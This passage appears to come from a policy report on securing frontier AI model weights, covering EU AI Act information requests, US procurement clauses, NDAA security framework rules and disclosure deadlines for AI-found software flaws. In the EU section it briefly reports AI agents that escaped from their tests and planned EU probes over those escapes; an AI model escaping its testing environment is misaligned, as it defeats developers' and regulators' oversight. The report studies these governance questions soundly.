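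TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in October that the Commission had sent security questions to about ten developers of the most advanced models and copyright questions to about 20 companies. She named OpenAI and Anthropic and said that several Chinese firms had also received binding requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The security questions covered physical, human and AI-related threats to the models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some developers got no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

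Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for AI systems, companies may ignore a simple request. But according to Mondaq, developers of general-purpose models can face the full fine for ignoring one or giving a misleading answer.

A company's written answers can describe its security, but finding out whether a thief could get in requires a test of its network, and the AI Office is not well placed to run one. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety, and probably only some of them know how to attack a data centre. Mondaq describes a power to inspect premises in connection with AI systems, but for general-purpose models it mentions only requests for information and evaluations of the model, which would show what Heron can do but not who could steal it.

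It is also unclear whether the Act protects a model before release, when it is worth most to a thief. Some lawyers say that the Act covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official, discussing agents that had escaped from their tests, answered that the rules don't apply during testing unless the model gets out and affects the EU market. A thief who copied unreleased weights and ran them quietly outside Europe might not trigger the rules. Companies that signed the code have less excuse for leaving unreleased models unprotected, because the code commits them to protecting a model throughout its lifecycle, according to ASIS International's summary.

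The Commission may soon have to defend its interpretation. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies over those escapes, possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies to its requests.

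California's SB 53 explicitly covers unreleased weights. It mainly requires a company to publish its own safety framework and follow it. Its reporting rule is much narrower, because theft of weights or unauthorised access to them counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a company's best model, the company might therefore not have to report it to California until somebody was hurt, long after a warning would have been most useful to defenders. Otherwise, the California and European rules overlap enough that METR (2025) published a safety framework template that draws on both.

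### What governments can add

A fine gives a company a reason to spend money on security but no information about who is about to attack. Intelligence agencies sometimes have that information. They might learn that a foreign service has approached one of a developer's engineers or studied its suppliers, and a warning would let the developer act before anything was stolen. But a precise warning can reveal how the agency found out, so officials may give one that is too vague to use unless some of the company's security staff have clearances and can hear the details.

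Governments can also help to vet staff. An employer can check a criminal record and call former managers, but it can't see whether an applicant has had contact with a foreign intelligence service. Requiring full security clearances would go further, but it would exclude many of the foreign AI researchers in the United States, which grants clearances almost only to its own citizens. Vetting only the small group of people who can copy model weights would give most of the benefit and exclude far fewer researchers. The vetting would have to include contractors, given how the chat group reached Mythos Preview.

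The NSA might help most by staging a realistic attack on the developer's own network. Private firms can imitate criminals well, but the NSA knows from experience how states break in. The agency could try to steal a harmless file the size of Heron's weights, then show the company how it succeeded. Developers may hesitate because the test would reveal their weaknesses to a spy agency. They could limit that risk by agreeing beforehand who may keep the results and for how long.

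Executive Order 14409 makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. But the text printed in the Federal Register contains no programme for vetting developers' staff or testing their networks. Its specific protections for models apply when a developer shares a model with the government.

### Does lending a model make it easier to steal?

The order provides for "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure while officials have access to a covered model, but it doesn't define "appropriate". Nobody can sue to enforce the order, so a developer that wants a remedy for a leak must rely on a separate agreement with the government or on another law.

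The risk a loan adds depends on what the developer hands over. If officials use Heron through a connection to the company's computers, there is no second copy of the weights to steal, and the added risk comes from more people having accounts, as with any group of partners. If the company puts the weights on government machines, thieves have a second place to steal them from, and a site that holds several developers' models is a more attractive target than any one company.

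The risk of theft or loss also grows with the length of the loan. Suppose, for illustration, that a government site has a 5% chance each year of losing a copy. A 30-day loan would add a risk of about 0.4%, while a copy kept for three years would add about 14%. Deleting the weights on time would therefore reduce the risk more than small improvements in the site's defences. The order limits access to 30 days but has no clause on deletion, although the unpublished framework may cover it.

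A government's copy of a model may be at least as secure as the developer's. Military and intelligence agencies run isolated networks built to withstand attacks by other states, a level of protection that a developer at level 3 can't offer. But government networks can be breached too. In the autumn of 2026, intruders got into several federal departments, reportedly including the CIA.

Keeping Heron on the company's computers looks safer, but it could expose the NSA's secret benchmark. If the agency sent its test tasks to the company's servers, staff there might be able to read them in the logs. The NSA therefore has a reason to ask for the weights, and the company has a reason to refuse. Specialised hardware could ease the conflict by hiding the weights from the agency and the tasks from the company. Until both sides trust such hardware, either the company has to expose its weights or the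 NSA has to expose its tasks, and the public text of the order doesn't settle which.

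## How much leverage does government purchasing give?

Governments are customers as well as regulators, so they can refuse to buy Heron until its developer guards the weights better than the law requires. They often need no new statute for this, because a company that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else. The law firm Wiley notes in *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026) that Executive Order 14409 disclaims any mandatory licence for releasing a model. A contract can still turn what the order merely invites into a duty, but only for companies that want the sale.

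Officials can attach conditions at several stages of a purchase. Eligibility rules determine who may bid. Under an authorisation scheme such as FedRAMP, a cloud service must pass a security review before agencies put their data on it. Contract clauses set out what the winner must do, and a "flow-down" clause requires the winner to impose the same duties on its subcontractors. Flow-down matters for AI because agencies often buy a model inside another company's product. An agency might buy an office assistant from a software firm that rents Heron through a cloud company, and have no contract with Heron's developer.

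### From memo to contract to court

If the White House wanted AI suppliers to report serious flaws in their products within 72 hours of finding them, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending, would put this in a memo. Such memos bind agencies, not companies. In its main memo on buying AI, M-25-22 of April 2025, OMB tells agencies to stop suppliers from training on government data without consent, avoid depending on a single supplier and favour American AI. In another, from December 2025, it tells them how to buy models that meet the administration's "unbiased AI principles".

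Agency lawyers then turn the memo into a clause. The usual route is formal rulemaking, which can take more than a year and involves publishing a draft and considering public comments. A faster route is a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from its own purchasing regulation for a whole category of contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that much of the government uses, approved a batch of these in January (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*). New contracts would carry the 72-hour clause from the start, but older ones would usually get it only when the contractor agreed to a change.

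Suppose one of the developer's engineers finds a serious flaw in Heron at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The developer's report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday. But if the agency bought Heron through the software firm and the cloud company, and each company has 72 hours to report after learning of the flaw, the agency might not hear until Wednesday of the following week. The clause could prevent this by giving companies further down the chain less time, or by requiring the developer to tell the agency directly.

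They would also have to define "finding". If Heron searches the developer's own code overnight and produces 500 unchecked reports, it isn't obvious that the developer has found 500 flaws. Reviewers judged about 9% of Mythos Preview's serious findings in open-source code to be false, and at that rate the agency would receive about 45 false alarms. Counting the reporting deadline from when a person confirms the flaw would avoid this, but a company could then delay its report by delaying the check.

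If the company misses the deadline, the official who manages the contract, called the contracting officer, can demand a correction, record poor performance that counts against the company in later bids, or end the contract. In serious cases, an agency can also bar the company from federal work. If the company knowingly claimed payment while hiding a breach that mattered to the government's decision to pay, the Justice Department can sue under the False Claims Act for three times the government's losses, plus penalties. The government can do these things only if someone notices that the report was late. The agency can't see the developer's internal records, so it would most likely find out from an employee, and the act gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers.

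Congress has considered something similar. GovWin's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists a section that would require federal contractors to have vulnerability disclosure policies. Such a policy gives outsiders a way to report flaws to a company but doesn't by itself make the company tell its customers about them.

### The clause for civilian agencies

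GSA issued an AI contract clause as a class deviation on 28 September 2026, and MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that it took effect on 19 October. Formal rulemaking is still to follow. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that GSA also planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, a marketplace of pre-negotiated contracts, on 6 November.

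The clause applies when an agency buys a product in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. The contractor must report a security incident that may affect that data within 72 hours of discovering it, and send daily updates until the incident is over. It must keep the data separate from other customers' data, and it can't train on the data unless the contract allows it. It must also disclose whether anyone has altered the model at a foreign government's request. For AI agents, the contractor must provide a summary of the steps the system records, which would help investigators find out what an agent did if something goes wrong.

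Under the clause, contractors need written consent to keep or process government data anywhere other than on agreed premises or on services that FedRAMP has authorised. Since 2025, FedRAMP has been introducing a faster process that relies more on automated checks, and it has given AI services priority. Its review covers the service the agency uses, but may not cover the research machines on which a developer trains Heron, which also hold the weights.

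The GSA clause has a similar gap because it is meant to protect the government's data. If a foreign intelligence service copied Heron's weights without touching that data, the contractor might not have to report the theft under the 72-hour rule. The rule also doesn't require developers to report flaws, so a developer that found a dangerous weakness in Heron before anyone had exploited it could fix it quietly.

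GSA had asked for much more in March. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA had substantially revised the clause by June, after industry had objected. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the March draft banned AI components made or controlled by foreign entities. The June draft removed that ban but would still have required reports of any incident at any company handling government data, even if the data was safe. The final version dropped this reporting requirement too. It accepts a report made under FedRAMP's or CISA's rules if the report contains substantially the same information and the contracting officer gets it at the same time.

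Most of these retreats probably weaken security only slightly. An agency gains nothing from receiving the same report twice, and many irrelevant reports would make the important ones harder to notice. GSA also kept some strong powers. It can suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft would have let it do so only until the supplier fixed the problem, as FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* points out. But if the government ends a contract because the supplier broke it, the supplier is liable for the cost of removing the system only up to 25% of the order's value. On a $2 million order that is $500,000, which would not worry a large developer.

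### What Congress told the Pentagon to require

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, goes further than GSA in protecting the models themselves. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires. The framework must cover theft, tampering, insider threats and the supply chain. It applies to model weights, source code, training data and the methods used to build the model.

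The strictest requirements apply to the most capable systems, which skilled attackers most want. Contractors must give these systems protection "similar to" that of the government's national security systems, which is probably well beyond what most frontier developers have today. The Pentagon must then change its contract rules, or take similar action, to make contractors follow the framework. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the framework will also become part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's scheme for checking contractors' security.

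The words "similar action" matter because changing only the ordinary defence purchasing rules wouldn't cover deals like OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon. That was a prototype agreement, and most of those rules don't apply to prototype agreements. Section 1513 covers any company that develops, stores or hosts AI for the Pentagon under a "contract or other agreement".

If a developer serves the same Heron to everyone, it has only one set of weights to protect, so a Pentagon rule about those weights would also protect the model that banks and hospitals use. However, the developer could build a separate military version and argue that the rule covers only that one. The ordinary Heron would then be no better protected than before, though almost as dangerous as the military version if stolen. To prevent this, the Pentagon would have to apply the framework to the original model as well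 as the version it buys.

Section 1513 sets no deadline for finishing the framework, and requires only a progress report to Congress within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. It also requires the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development, so a developer could cite the section to argue for weaker rules. Section 1512 covers the Pentagon's own practices. It requires a security policy for the department's AI within 180 days, according to a summary of U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), and a report to Congress by 31 August. The report must identify gaps and recommend any new powers or money the department needs, as Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* explains.

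Congress could add a deadline in next year's act. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version in early June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). But the two chambers had not agreed on a final text by mid-November, when Senator Tim Kaine predicted in Defense Daily's *Kaine* that they would resolve it together with the defence spending bill.

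The Pentagon can protect models on its own machines without waiting for the framework. In 2026 it made agreements with several AI companies to use their models on classified networks, where the department controls who enters the building and what data leaves. But the developer usually keeps the original weights on its commercial systems, and a thief would probably try to steal those first.

### What $200 million buys

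In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and $47 billion in May 2026.

| | Start of 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's annualised revenue | $1 billion | $47 billion |
| The full $200 million as a share | 20% | 0.4% |
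| $100 million a year for two years, as a share | 10% | 0.2% |

The 20% figure overstates how much leverage the Pentagon ever had. Anthropic said its annualised revenue had passed $5 billion by August 2025, so the ceiling was only about 4% of revenue soon after the company signed. The Pentagon also does not have to spend up to the ceiling. When it announced OpenAI's agreement, it had committed just under $2 million of the $200 million.

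Before accepting a clause, a developer would compare the profit from the sale with the cost of complying. A clause that changes only the government's copy of Heron might cost a few million dollars a year, which a developer would probably pay to keep $100 million in sales. A clause that delays every release costs much more. A developer with revenue of $47 billion a year takes in about $3.9 billion a month. If a month's delay cost it just 3% of that, it would lose about $118 million, more than a year's income from the contract. So the government can probably use purchasing to get separate storage and prompt incident reports, but the contract alone isn't worth enough to make up for a slower launch.

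Anthropic's dispute with the US government has come close to testing how much leverage purchasing gives. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts that the administration ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology in early 2026, after a disagreement with the Pentagon over terms of use. Anthropic fought the government in court, but its revenue still reached $47 billion that May. Losing federal customers may have reduced its sales, but clearly did not threaten its survival.

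The government has also used its buying power to get lower prices. From August 2025, Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026) reports that this offer was due to end on 31 October 2026 and that GSA had agreed a 40% discount on usage. OpenAI gives agencies 50% off for 27 months. GSA says its deals for advanced AI have saved about $1.6 billion. But a company that earns half the normal price has less reason to accept costly security terms. An agency could offer to pay more in return for stronger protection of model weights.

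Federal spending on AI may soon be much larger. The administration's fiscal 2027 defence request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is almost as much as Anthropic's annualised revenue in May, though most of it would presumably go to companies that make chips and build data centres. Owning the infrastructure would still give the Pentagon more control over security, because developers would have to put their models on its machines. The money was part of a separate budget package that Congress had not passed when the Senate committee released its bill, and House appropriators called the plan "risky and uncoordinated".

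### What the revenue figures miss

A developer may value government work for more than the contract revenue. Classified projects let its engineers learn from problems they would not see elsewhere, and passing a strict government review can reassure a bank choosing between two models. Lawyers at Freshfields observe that defence contractors who invested early in meeting the Pentagon's security rules gained a competitive edge. Companies with federal contracts may also feel obliged to join officially voluntary schemes. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) raises this possibility for early government access to models and advises technology managers to treat the word "voluntary" as provisional.

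The government also has leverage through its contractors. Suppose that Heron's developer earns $100 million a year from agencies directly and another $300 million from software firms whose federal products run on Heron. If the developer refused a flow-down clause, those firms would have to switch to a competitor's model for their federal customers, and the developer could lose $400 million a year instead of $100 million. Some of the firms might switch for all their customers, because maintaining two versions of a product is expensive.

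But a small software firm may be unable to get Heron's developer to sign anything. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that contractors can be responsible for meeting the GSA clause even when they don't control the underlying model. They depend on its developer to tell them about incidents and changes. GSA requires "best efforts" in checking subcontractors, which a firm can partly show by collecting signed statements from them. The firm might collect these statements and still know very little about how the developer protects Heron.

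Open-weight models are harder still to influence through purchasing, because a software firm can download one for free without signing a contract with its developer that could include the duties. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, told GSA that the June draft's flow-down duties were unworkable for such developers. Nvidia argued that duties should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause largely does this by applying flow-down only to subcontractors that handle government data. This is sensible for protecting data, but it gives the clause little influence over the companies that publish open models, which attackers can use as freely as agencies can.

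### Did earlier rules change security?

Since the end of 2017, the Pentagon has required defence contractors that handle sensitive information to meet 110 security rules. At first the contractors mostly vouched for their own compliance. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that they were not consistently using even basic protections such as strong passwords and multi-factor login.

A company's assessment of its own security can be far from the truth. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, gave itself 104 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. In July 2022, an outside consultant told it that the true score was −142. According to the Justice Department, MORSECORP didn't correct the record until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million. Freshfields describes a steady run of similar settlements that year. Such settlements make lying riskier,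 but they come years after the weak security they punish.

The Pentagon responded with CMMC, which adds outside assessors for many contracts. It began to appear in new contracts in November 2025, with the main phase of outside assessments scheduled for a year later, so it is too recent to show whether contractors suffer fewer break-ins. The earlier failures suggest that AI rules under section 1513 should include outside checks from the beginning, since a developer's own claim to meet the strictest level would be weak evidence.

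Software suppliers had a lighter rule. From 2022, OMB told agencies to collect signed statements that suppliers followed secure development practices. In January 2026 it withdrew the requirement, calling the process unproven and burdensome, and let each agency decide what to ask for. The statements may have led some companies to improve how they write code, but the policy's success is hard to judge because there is no good public measure of whether the software had fewer flaws.

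Britain has a simpler scheme with somewhat better evidence. Since 2014, companies have needed a certificate called Cyber Essentials for many central government contracts that involve personal data or IT services. It covers five basic kinds of protection and requires companies to install patches for serious vulnerabilities within 14 days, much faster than the median of 43 days in Verizon's data. The British government says that organisations with these protections make 92% fewer insurance claims. Careful companies are more likely to get certified, so the certificate can't account for the whole difference. But the protections are known to stop common attacks, so they probably account for some of it. The scheme wasn't designed to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing model weights.

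The European Union relies less on purchasing because the AI Act's security duty applies to the most capable models on its market, regardless of who buys them. A developer would have to leave the whole European market to avoid the EU's rules, whereas it can avoid American purchasing terms by giving up federal customers. The Commission has also published voluntary model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require public buyers to consider a product's security and how well its maker handles flaws.

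### Fewer bidders and unrelated terms

Security rules burden small companies most. The Pentagon estimated that an outside CMMC assessment would cost a small company about $105,000 every three years and a larger one about $118,000. That is more than 10% of revenue for a firm with $1 million of defence sales over that period, but about 0.01% for one with $1 billion. The Senate's draft of the fiscal 2026 act asked for a report on how small businesses were coping with the certification (Friedman, 2025, *Senate policy bill orders cyber framework for AI procurement*). If small firms leave, agencies will depend on fewer suppliers, and a flaw in one supplier's product will affect more of the government.

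Frontier developers can easily afford an assessment, so the objection about cost applies more to the companies that build products on their models. Governments could partly address it by requiring each developer to prove its model's security once and letting those companies reuse the result, much as agencies reuse a FedRAMP review.

Box-ticking is harder to avoid, because companies can pass a checklist by showing an assessor visible evidence, such as a written policy, and attack methods change faster than contract rules. A contract could instead require a staged attempt to steal the model, like the one the NSA could make, and require the developer to fix any weaknesses that let it succeed. That would be expensive, so it makes sense only for the few models that attackers most want.

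Purchasing terms can also serve aims unrelated to security. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to GSA's June draft, partly over its "unbiased AI principles". That draft required models to be neutral and free of "ideological dogmas". The final clause asks only for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, but the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but says nobody can be sure what this phrase means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still use the clause to pressure a supplier, though he considers the final text much less open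 to abuse than the drafts.

These terms weaken the security ones because a developer must accept or refuse the whole clause. If it refuses because of the ideological test, the agency also loses the 72-hour reports and the limits on where its data may go. Congress limited section 1513 to security, which gives developers one less reason to refuse it. GSA could do the same by moving the ideological test out of its data clause during the formal rulemaking.

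## What should happen to a flaw that an AI finds?

A government contract can require a developer to report problems in the product it sells, but it has no effect on the thousands of flaws that models find in other people's software, much of which volunteers maintain without pay. For those flaws, the finder decides whom to tell and when to publish, usually under a policy it wrote itself. In November 2026, Google and Anthropic both announced that they would give software makers much less time to fix a flaw before publishing it.

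### From finding to publication

Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, finds a flaw in an open-source library that opens image files. Under coordinated disclosure, Heron's developer goes through six steps:

1. An engineer reproduces the flaw and checks that an attacker could reach it in ordinary use.
2. The engineer works out who maintains the library. This can be slow if the original author has left or other companies have copied the code into their products.
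3. The developer sends the maintainer a private report with the affected versions, the steps to reproduce the flaw and, if possible, a fix. It avoids the project's public list of bugs, where attackers could read the report too.
4. The two sides agree on a publication date, or the developer tells the maintainer its deadline.
5. The maintainer writes, tests and releases a patch, and often requests a CVE record.
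6. The developer publishes the technical details, so that other people can check the patch, look for signs of past attacks and search for the same mistake elsewhere.

People argue most about the deadline for disclosing a flaw. A software maker can save money by leaving a secret flaw unfixed, because its customers bear most of the harm if someone attacks them. With a deadline, the maker knows that its customers will hear about the flaw on a set day, whether or not a patch is ready. Customers can then at least switch off the affected feature. But attackers learn about the flaw on the same day, so the finder is threatening a step that could hurt the people it wants to protect.

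Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, popularised the 90-day deadline. Around 2020 the team wrote that software makers were fixing 97.7% of the flaws it reported in time, according to Security Magazine. The team therefore rarely had to publish details of a flaw that was still unfixed.

From 2021, Project Zero's *90+30 policy* added 30 days for users to install the patch. If a vendor released a patch on day 47, the team published the details on day 77. If the vendor had no patch by day 90, the team published anyway, although a vendor that was nearly ready could ask for another 14 days. When attackers were already using a flaw, the vendor had 7 days instead of 90. Hardware is harder to repair, and the team allowed extra time for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processors.

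### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Anthropic gives maintainers 90 days for any flaw it reports before the end of 2026. For flaws reported later, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives them 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If nobody answers within 15 days, Anthropic aims to pass the report to an outside coordinator, an organisation that helps finders and maintainers deal with each other.

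Once a patch is out, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details. *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, in Infosecurity Magazine, notes that the wait used to be 45 days. But Anthropic also aims to share "details" as soon as a patch exists, and the policy doesn't explain how these differ from the full technical details. VulnCheck, the data firm that audited Anthropic's ledger, complained in June that an earlier version of the policy seemed to contradict itself.

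OpenAI sets no fixed deadline for publishing a flaw. It called this choice "developer-friendly" in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) and expected that the more complex flaws its models would find might take longer to repair. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent. It may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if it can't reach the maintainer, or if the maintainer hasn't acted diligently. Without a fixed deadline, the maintainer has to guess how long OpenAI will wait. OpenAI may also tell CISA or a similar body abroad about the flaw.

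| | Project Zero | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a serious flaw | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | 90 days; 30 for reports from 1 January 2027 | None |
| Deadline for a lesser flaw | Same as for a serious one | 90 days; 45 for reports from 1 January 2027 | None |
| Extra time | Rarely, for hardware | 14 days on request, under the new policy | No deadline to extend |
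| Flaw that attackers are using | Separate Google policy | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | May publish without consent |

OpenAI promises that a security engineer will review every flaw that an automated system finds before the company reports it. Anthropic labels reports that come from AI and promises that a human researcher has "generally" confirmed each one. By 2 November, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), the company had sent maintainers 5,087 findings in 680 open-source projects. Outside security firms had checked 1,862 of them. Anthropic sent the other 3,225, or 63%, without this independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Its own staff may have reviewed many of these, but Anthropic warns that they may include false positives.

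While maintainers work on repairs, Anthropic's ledger gives the public limited information about each flaw. An entry begins as a hash, a cryptographic fingerprint like those the company published in April. Anthropic adds the severity ratings after it sends the report, and names the project and the type of flaw when the disclosure window closes. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't rewritten the finding. The dates are less certain because Anthropic takes them from its own records, and a date can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash.

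Anthropic has not always kept to its deadlines. In June, VulnCheck counted ten findings that were still not public after 90 days. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days on overdue flaws of high or critical severity. This was probably better for users than publishing many unfixed flaws at once. But if maintainers come to expect extra time, they will feel less pressure to meet the deadline.

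### Many finders, fast exploits

The 90-day deadline made sense when a finder could expect to be the only one who knew of a flaw. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, describes telling an online shop in April 2026 that anyone could complete a purchase for zero dollars. He learned that he was the eleventh person to report the flaw in six weeks, and he asks how many others had found it and kept quiet.

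One web shop with an obvious mistake may not be typical, but something similar has happened with harder targets. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes critical vulnerabilities in PHP. The company Calif found one of them using GPT-5.6 Sol, and the security firm Wiz independently discovered and reported the vulnerabilities. In another case, a researcher agreed with the makers of Linux distributions to keep a flaw secret for five days while they prepared patches. Within hours, other people who had found the same type of flaw published it, before any distribution had a patch ready.

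Even when a fix arrives in time, people now have less time to install it before attackers can exploit the flaw. After the makers of React, a popular tool for building websites, released several security patches, Anand compared the old and new code and had a language model help him write an exploit. He had one in 30 minutes, when the same work used to take experienced people days. He is experienced himself, so a beginner might take longer. Writing for Google's Project Zero, Silvanovich (2026) similarly argues in *Policy and Disclosure* that defenders should assume, as a rough model, that attackers can use a flaw as soon as its patch comes out.

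This weakens the case for Project Zero's extra 30 days. The team had kept details private to give users time to install the patch, but an attacker with a model can get the details from the patch. Users who believe the flaw is still secret may also put off the update.

### From bad reports to too many good ones

Maintainers first complained about AI because of false reports. Models write convincing reports of flaws that don't exist, and a maintainer may need hours to be sure that one is wrong. Paid rewards made this worse. If a report costs a dollar to generate and has a 1% chance of earning $500, the sender profits on average, however much of the maintainer's time the report wastes. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg permanently ended curl's paid rewards because of a flood of poor AI-generated reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

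Ending the payments removed one reason to send bad reports. Open-source projects still received good ones, and Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, told the magazine that maintainers began getting many more of them in the spring of 2026. Robinson said Stenberg had completely changed his opinion of AI tools, although Stenberg's own results with Mythos were poor.

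In May, Linux founder Linus Torvalds called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". Researchers were running the same AI tools on the same code and reporting the same vulnerabilities. In August, the team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Infosecurity Magazine that its security inbox was receiving roughly 70 reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes a message from Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, describing a "seemingly unending deluge".

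IT Brew's *How cybersecurity pros can handle a tide of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* reports that Google's threat researchers found that vulnerability disclosures doubled between January and July 2026. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* cites VulnCheck's estimate that the year's total had passed 100,000 by November, more than double the figure for all of 2025. These counts partly reflect how much effort people put into searching, so they don't mean that software became twice as dangerous, but maintainers still have to deal with the reports.

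Anthropic's figures show roughly how far repairs have fallen behind. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported flaws in 281 projects on 22 May. By 2 November the total had risen by 3,491, or about 21 reports a day. Maintainers had by then patched 629 of Anthropic's findings in total. Even if they had patched all of those after 22 May, they would have averaged fewer than four a day.

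### A queue of 70 reports a month

Imagine a project whose inbox looks like OpenSSL's. It receives 70 reports a month and has enough people to deal with 20. (The 20 is an assumption, and OpenSSL's real capacity may be quite different.) The backlog grows by 50 a month. If the team takes reports in the order they arrive, each new one waits until the team has finished everything ahead of it. With *a* arrivals and capacity for *c* reports a month, a report that arrives after *t* months waits

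$$W = \frac{(a-c)\,t}{c}$$

months. Here that is 2.5*t*. After 36 days, or about five weeks, the backlog is 60 reports and a new one waits 90 days before anyone starts on it. A new report reaches a 30-day wait after only 12 days.

Suppose that 70% of the reports are duplicates and someone else removes them before they reach the team. Only 21 remain, so the backlog grows by just one a month. Alternatively, a good patch with each report might halve the work and raise the team's capacity to 40 reports a month.

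| Change | Reports a month | Capacity a month | New reports wait 30 days after | New reports wait 90 days after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 70 | 20 | 12 days | 36 days |
| A fix comes with each report | 70 | 40 | 40 days | 120 days |
| Someone removes duplicates first | 21 | 20 | 20 months | 5 years |
| Both | 21 | 40 | never | never |

On these numbers, removing duplicates helps far more than doubling the team's speed. But somebody still has to recognise the 49 duplicates. If each takes an hour, that is more than a week's work for one person, so the project gains much less if its own staff have to do it. Duplicates can also be hard to recognise when two reports describe the same mistake in different words. Even Anthropic missed many among its own reported findings, which is partly why it lowered three of its totals in November, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

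Real maintainers try to deal with the worst flaws first rather than work strictly in order. If 15 of the 70 reports are serious, a team with capacity for 20 can handle those promptly and let the others wait. This works only if the severity ratings are reliable, and Garrity found that Claude rates flaws as serious far more often than maintainers do. At Claude's rate, 64 of the 70 reports would look urgent, and the team would have to rate them all again.

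### Shorter or longer deadlines?

Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that Project Zero consulted the vendors it reports to most often. The vendors feared that a sudden change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers. They also warned that they might have to fix Project Zero's findings before more dangerous flaws, and that a vendor that could not meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero responded by phasing in the shorter deadlines, with the 30-day one starting in 2028. Anthropic's shorter deadlines take effect about six weeks after their announcement.

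Project Zero's new rule already gives vendors a stronger reason to patch quickly. Under the old rule, a patch on day 83 led to publication on day 113. The team now publishes on day 90, so users have a week to install that patch before the details are public. A patch on day 10 gives them 80 days, compared with 30 under the old rule. The team also no longer has to argue with vendors about whether a flaw counts as fixed, which took more time as the number of findings grew.

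Whether a shorter deadline makes users safer depends on how likely someone else is to find the flaw. If people with bad intentions find it at an average rate of *r* a day, the chance that at least one has found it within *D* days is

$$1-e^{-rD}$$

Anand's flaw drew eleven honest reports in 42 days, while a hypothetical obscure flaw might have one honest finder a year. This comparison assumes one dishonest finder for every 20 honest ones.

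| Chance that a dishonest person finds the flaw | Within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Eleven honest reports in six weeks | 32% | 54% | 69% |
| One honest report a year | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

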